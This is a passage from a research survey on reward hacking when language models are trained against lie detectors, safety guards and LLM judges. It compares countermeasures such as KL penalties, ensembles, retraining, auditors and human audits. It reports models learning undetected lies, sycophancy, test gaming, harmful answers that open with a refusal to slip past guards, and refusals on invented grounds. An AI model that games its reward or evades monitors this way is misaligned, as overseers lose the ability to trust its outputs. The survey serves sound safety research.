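*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured the effect of recall, the share of lies a detector catches, more systematically. Each of its 65,000 examples gives a chatbot some background facts and a question about them. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the lying answer says nothing has. The researchers simulated human raters who prefer lies they do not notice by scoring an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

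They trained Llama models by reinforcement learning against a reward model and by direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from fixed pairs of answers without generating its own. The table covers three of the resulting models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
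| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the share of lies jumped above 85% once recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%, even though a typical lie at 70% recall earns 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1, or −0.1 points, and the truth earns 1. Lying would earn more than the truth on average only if recall were below one third. But the trained model learned to write the kind of lies that the detector misses, which earn 2 points each.

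The detector in this study worked on the original model's activations, so drift could not have helped the trained model, and all the evasion had to come from the text. Many lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

A strong KL penalty could make up for a mediocre detector. At about 70% recall, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell toward zero as β rose. At about 90% recall, β made much less difference. The penalty helps here because it keeps the model close to its starting point, which is mostly honest. If the starting model were dishonest, the penalty would preserve its dishonesty just as effectively.

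Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with recall above 90%, strong regularization toward a trusted model, training on fixed answers where possible, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. DPO's advantage comes from exploring less, which also makes it less effective at improving a model in other ways.

### Other routes to honesty, and their limits

Updating the probe during training can also help. The Zurich and Tübingen study refitted its probes after every change to the model, which raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. The study had no task reward that favoured dishonesty, so it did not test the conflict present in the coding runs. In its harmfulness experiments, the models rarely refused openly and often reinterpreted a dangerous request as harmless or wrote broken text.

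The probe can also be applied to a frozen copy of the original model, which removes the effect of drift but not of evasive text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting its factual errors. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. The rest came from corrections made while the probes monitored its answers.

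A low detector score cannot confirm that any of these methods has worked. Zhou and Tao penalized models for settling on their final answer early in their reasoning, which is typical of cheating in the coding task. In all six runs, the median score at the end was zero, yet the share of cheating programs ranged from 9% to 94%. In the worst runs, the models opened with generic planning sentences and cheated afterwards. Only the hidden tests could tell the runs apart. (Their separate test of a probe says little about probes, because they applied it at a different position in the text from the one where they had validated it.)

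The evidence on model size is thin. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues tested only a 4-billion-parameter model. The largest models in the Atlas have at least 70 billion parameters, still well below the largest current systems. The tasks are also unusually easy to check, since a short program either passes the hidden tests or fails them, whereas people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

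Training against safety guards has also used much weaker KL penalties than the 0.1 at which Taufeeque and colleagues reliably obtained honest models. Lee and colleagues used 0.001 in their main runs, and Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty.

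## Tests of countermeasures

Researchers have also tested countermeasures other than a stronger KL penalty. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several on the same tasks in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B against reward models that it could exploit by giving in to users who wrongly disagreed with it (sycophancy), or by writing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem (gaming).

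| Countermeasure | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

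Every countermeasure reduced gaming, but even the best left it at nearly five times its original rate. The reward models in these tests scored general quality rather than safety, so the countermeasures may rank differently for safety classifiers.

### Retraining the judge on its failures

The most direct remedy is to collect texts that the judge got wrong, label them correctly and train the judge further on them. Beigi and colleagues had a second language model search for exploits and retrained the reward model on them, which cut gaming from 57% to 32%. They attribute the remaining gap to the fix being applied only once, so the trained model can eventually get around it.

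Tests on held-out attacks can make a hardened guard look more robust than it is. Kanwat (2026) reports in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* that hardening a guard cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, but a search guided by the guard's score still beat it on 47 of 50 items. The hardened judge in *AdvJudge-Zero* also did much worse against a new search than against held-out strings. Held-out attacks usually resemble those used for retraining, while a new search can find other kinds, so developers need to run a new search against every hardened version.

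Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested eight defences that can be added around a judge without changing the judge itself. None was best on all three of robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost.

### Hiding or rounding the score

A guided search needs a score to tell which changes help, so a guard that returns only a verdict should be harder to search against. But a guard used as a filter can't hide its verdict, because users notice when it blocks a reply, and the verdict is enough for someone who simply makes many attempts.

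The equivalent in training is to round the guard's probability to a reward of 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B twice on Jev's probability and twice on the rounded version. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, which played no part in the reward, scored the answers. The table uses Qwen3Guard's labels and compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. A confident miss is a harmful answer to which Jev gave a probability of harm below 7%. The figures are shares of the answers to harmful prompts.

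| Reward | Harmful answers | Confident misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.5% → 0.5% |
| Probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.7% → 1.3% |
| Rounded, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Rounded, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

Rounding left far more harm, partly because it removes most of the information in the reward. For 92% of harmful prompts, all eight answers earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them, compared with 70% to 75% without rounding. Rounding also increased confident misses, though the reason is less clear. Qwen3Guard's labels show a significant increase only on medical and mental-health prompts, and gpt-oss-120b's show no significant change on those prompts.

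Someone relying only on HarmBench would have approved the rounded reward, since attack success on that benchmark still fell from 29% to about 16%. Lee and colleagues did not test intermediate versions with three or five levels.

### Refreshing the guard between rounds

Training moves a model's outputs away from the texts its safety classifier learned from. To counter this, people can label the model's latest outputs and retrain the classifier on them before the next round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this approach on a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, a large reward model compared answers to 1,000 instructions in place of human raters, and a much smaller reward model learned from the comparisons.

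Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but by less after the third, and some remained after the fourth in every design. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a sample of them. Restarting each round from the original model was the safest choice, because models that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

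A new version from the guard's vendor is no substitute for this. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test items with the next version of Jev, which agreed with the old one on at least 98% of the items in every dataset. On WildGuardTest it had 29 confident misses instead of 30. (The whole check cost 14 cents.)

### Ensembles

Averaging the scores of several judges should make exploitation harder, because a text that fools one judge may not fool the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gave early evidence for this, using the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues. Later work explains why the benefit is limited.

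*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies the formula from the theory section, where eight correlated verdicts were worth 1.7 independent ones, to ensembles of judges. In the paper's measurements, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

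Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper limit on how much the average score overstates the quality of the best-scoring candidate out of N. If the judges' errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the limit is proportional to

√(log N / equivalent number of independent judges).

By this formula, four judges worth 1.5 allow as much overstatement with 1,000 candidates as one judge does with 100.

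Disagreement between the judges does not reveal errors they share. If every judge overrates a text by the same amount, it gets the same scores as a text that really is that much better.

Combining several judges' scores brought modest practical gains. A very small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 arithmetic problems, and the judges' scores determined which one to keep. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct solution for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have reached 37%. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than the plain average.

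*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain from training on a proxy reward carries over to the true reward if the two are close enough, and derives how quickly averaging separately trained reward models helps. But averaging cannot remove an error that every training run produces. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was an average over four models from different developers, including the model being trained. The reward became smoother, but the trained model still found exploits that worked across the evaluators.

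Safety guards share errors too. Jev confidently missed 30 items on WildGuardTest. Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 of them, and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed three or four.

A cheaper design consults a stronger judge only when the first is uncertain, so the first judge's confident misses never reach the stronger one. The stronger judge might not catch them anyway. Lee and colleagues gave other judges ten answers that Jev had confidently passed and a human had labelled harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. However, none of the ten was labelled harmful by both human raters, so these may be borderline cases.

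### A separate judge for evaluation

A developer can also keep the second judge out of the reward and use it only to check the results. Lee and colleagues' two runs with WildGuard as the reward show why one such judge may not be enough. WildGuard's confident misses stayed at about 0.2% of the answers to harmful prompts according to Qwen3Guard's labels. They rose in both runs according to gpt-oss-120b's labels, and the rise in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant.

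Most of the answers behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. Feng and colleagues had shown that inserted refusals keep WildGuard from flagging harmful text, and here a model seems to have learned to add refusals by itself during training.

The runs also show a guard losing recall, much as the theory predicts. In the run with the significant rise, WildGuard confidently passed 10% of the answers gpt-oss-120b judged harmful at the start of training, and 66% of such answers late in training. Over the same period, the share of answers to harmful prompts that gpt-oss-120b judged harmful fell from about 10% to 3%, so the model became safer overall even though the guard missed most of the remaining harm. Nobody checked these labels by hand, so the exact figures depend on gpt-oss-120b's judgment.

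A separate judge can also be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, used them as the reward for other models, and evaluated the results with gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges gave their scores directly, the evaluation score eventually fell, revealing that the models were exploiting the small judges. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the evaluation score became very high, because the models trained against them had learned to refuse requests on invented grounds and vouch for their own refusals.

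Those judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so it is not surprising that they shared its weaknesses. But one of the trained models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing when GPT-4.1 was the judge. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, although it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. A separate judge is most useful where it disagrees with the reward, because people then know which answers to read.

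### Limits on optimization

KL penalties, early stopping and smaller samples limit how far a model can optimize against the judge without changing the judge itself. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, a KL penalty cut sycophancy by 14 percentage points but also lowered helpfulness by 9 points.

Lee and colleagues tried a penalty of β = 0.01, ten times their usual value, and halved the learning rate. Late in training, Qwen3Guard labeled 5.9% of the answers to harmful prompts as harmful, compared with 3% to 4% in the main runs. Confident misses still made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers. This β was only a tenth of the value that reliably produced honest models in the deception experiments.

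Early stopping helps if true quality rises before it falls, but sometimes quality hardly rises. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school arithmetic without a KL penalty, using judges that saw no reference answers. In 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers accepted rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so using the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller model made no clear gain even when correct answers were rewarded directly.

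The judges also failed quickly, losing 30% of their initial ability to reject wrong answers within 13 to 49 steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 answers. More accurate judges held up better. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge eventually lost about 40% of that ability, while a 1.5-billion-parameter one lost nearly all of it.

The judge's score keeps rising, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop, and outside measurements may fluctuate. In one run by Lee and colleagues, which used GPT-4o mini's verdicts as the reward on harmful prompts, attack success on HarmBench was 73% at step 100, 2% at step 200 and 8% at step 300.

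Reducing N in best-of-N has only a small effect on the limit Afrin and Shihab derived. The limit grows with √(log N), so cutting N from 10,000 to 100 lowers it by 29%.

### Auditing the reward during training

Adversarial Reward Auditing (the last row of the opening table) tries to detect exploits as they occur. In the first stage, a "hacker" model learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. An "auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, learns to distinguish the hacker's exploits from good answers. The hacker is also rewarded for evading the auditor, so the auditor has to keep improving.

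In the second stage, the developer freezes the auditor and trains the real model on

reward × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring answers, the auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%. A KL penalty, by contrast, also charges the model for harmless changes, which may explain why it cost so much more helpfulness.

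The auditor is now part of the reward, so the trained model can learn to evade it too, but only by changing its text, because the auditor reads a frozen model's activations. The auditor may also miss kinds of exploits the hacker never found. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on overlong answers detected each other's exploits fairly well (AUROC 0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from gaming was not far above chance (0.55 to 0.62). The method also needs the judge's activations, which rules out commercial judges that return only a probability.

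*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second kind of audit, for use after training. The audit compares the model's answers from before and after training, reconstructs a reward that would explain the change, and breaks this reward into features. It flags features that contribute unusually strongly to known exploits, and identified them with more than 90% precision. It doesn't require access to the original reward, but it needs examples of the exploit, so it may miss an unfamiliar one.

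### A human audit

To find out how much harm a guard is currently passing, people can read a random sample of the outputs it approves. If a share h of those outputs is harmful, the chance that 300 of them contain no harmful text is

(1 − h)^300.

If the harmful share h is 1%, the chance of finding no harmful texts in 300 is about 5%. Finding none therefore bounds the harmful share at about 1% with 95% confidence. When none of n texts are harmful, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 texts. If the readers find 12 harmful texts in 300, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%.

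These figures account only for sampling error. If the readers recognize only half of the harmful texts, finding none in 300 puts the upper bound on the harmful share at 2% instead of 1%.

The audit has to cover both flagged and approved outputs, because the flagged ones show the guard's precision and the approved ones show what it misses. Suppose a guard flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. Readers find that 80% of a sample of the flagged outputs are harmful, which implies 400 harmful outputs. They also find 12 harmful outputs in a sample of 300 approved ones, which implies about 380 among all 9,500 approved. The guard's recall is then 400 / 780, or 51%, so it misses about half of the harmful outputs, which an audit of flagged outputs alone would not reveal. Uncertainty from the approved sample alone gives a plausible range for recall of 38% to 65%.

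Lee and colleagues audited 200 answers from the end of two runs with Jev as the reward. Of 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 8 were harmful according to the final human labels. Qwen3Guard's counts of confident misses may therefore be several times too high, though this alone would not explain why the counts fell with one reward and rose with the other.

Among the answers that both judges called safe, the estimated harmful share was 0.1%. About 95% of these answers were refusals, but the sample included only 15 refusals. Even if all 15 were harmless, they would rule out only a harmful share above 18% among refusals. This matters little if refusals are harmless, but the sample would be much too small for a model like the WildGuard-trained one, whose harmful answers often open with a refusal.

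A developer has to repeat the audit as training proceeds, because each result applies only to the outputs sampled. Wang's judges deteriorated within a few dozen steps, so a clean audit at step 100 is weak evidence about step 200. But auditing more checkpoints also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If 20 checkpoints each have a harmful share of 1%, and the developer samples 300 texts from each, there is a 63% chance that at least one sample will contain no harmful texts. A developer who picks a checkpoint for its clean audit should audit it again with a fresh sample.

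A report that gives a guard's score should state the guard's version and threshold, whether it also served as the reward, and its precision and recall on the current model's outputs. In the example, the report would add that the guard provided the training reward and that its precision was 80% and its recall about 51% on the final model's outputs. It would also state that these figures are based on human labels and give the number of outputs labeled, both approved (300) and flagged.
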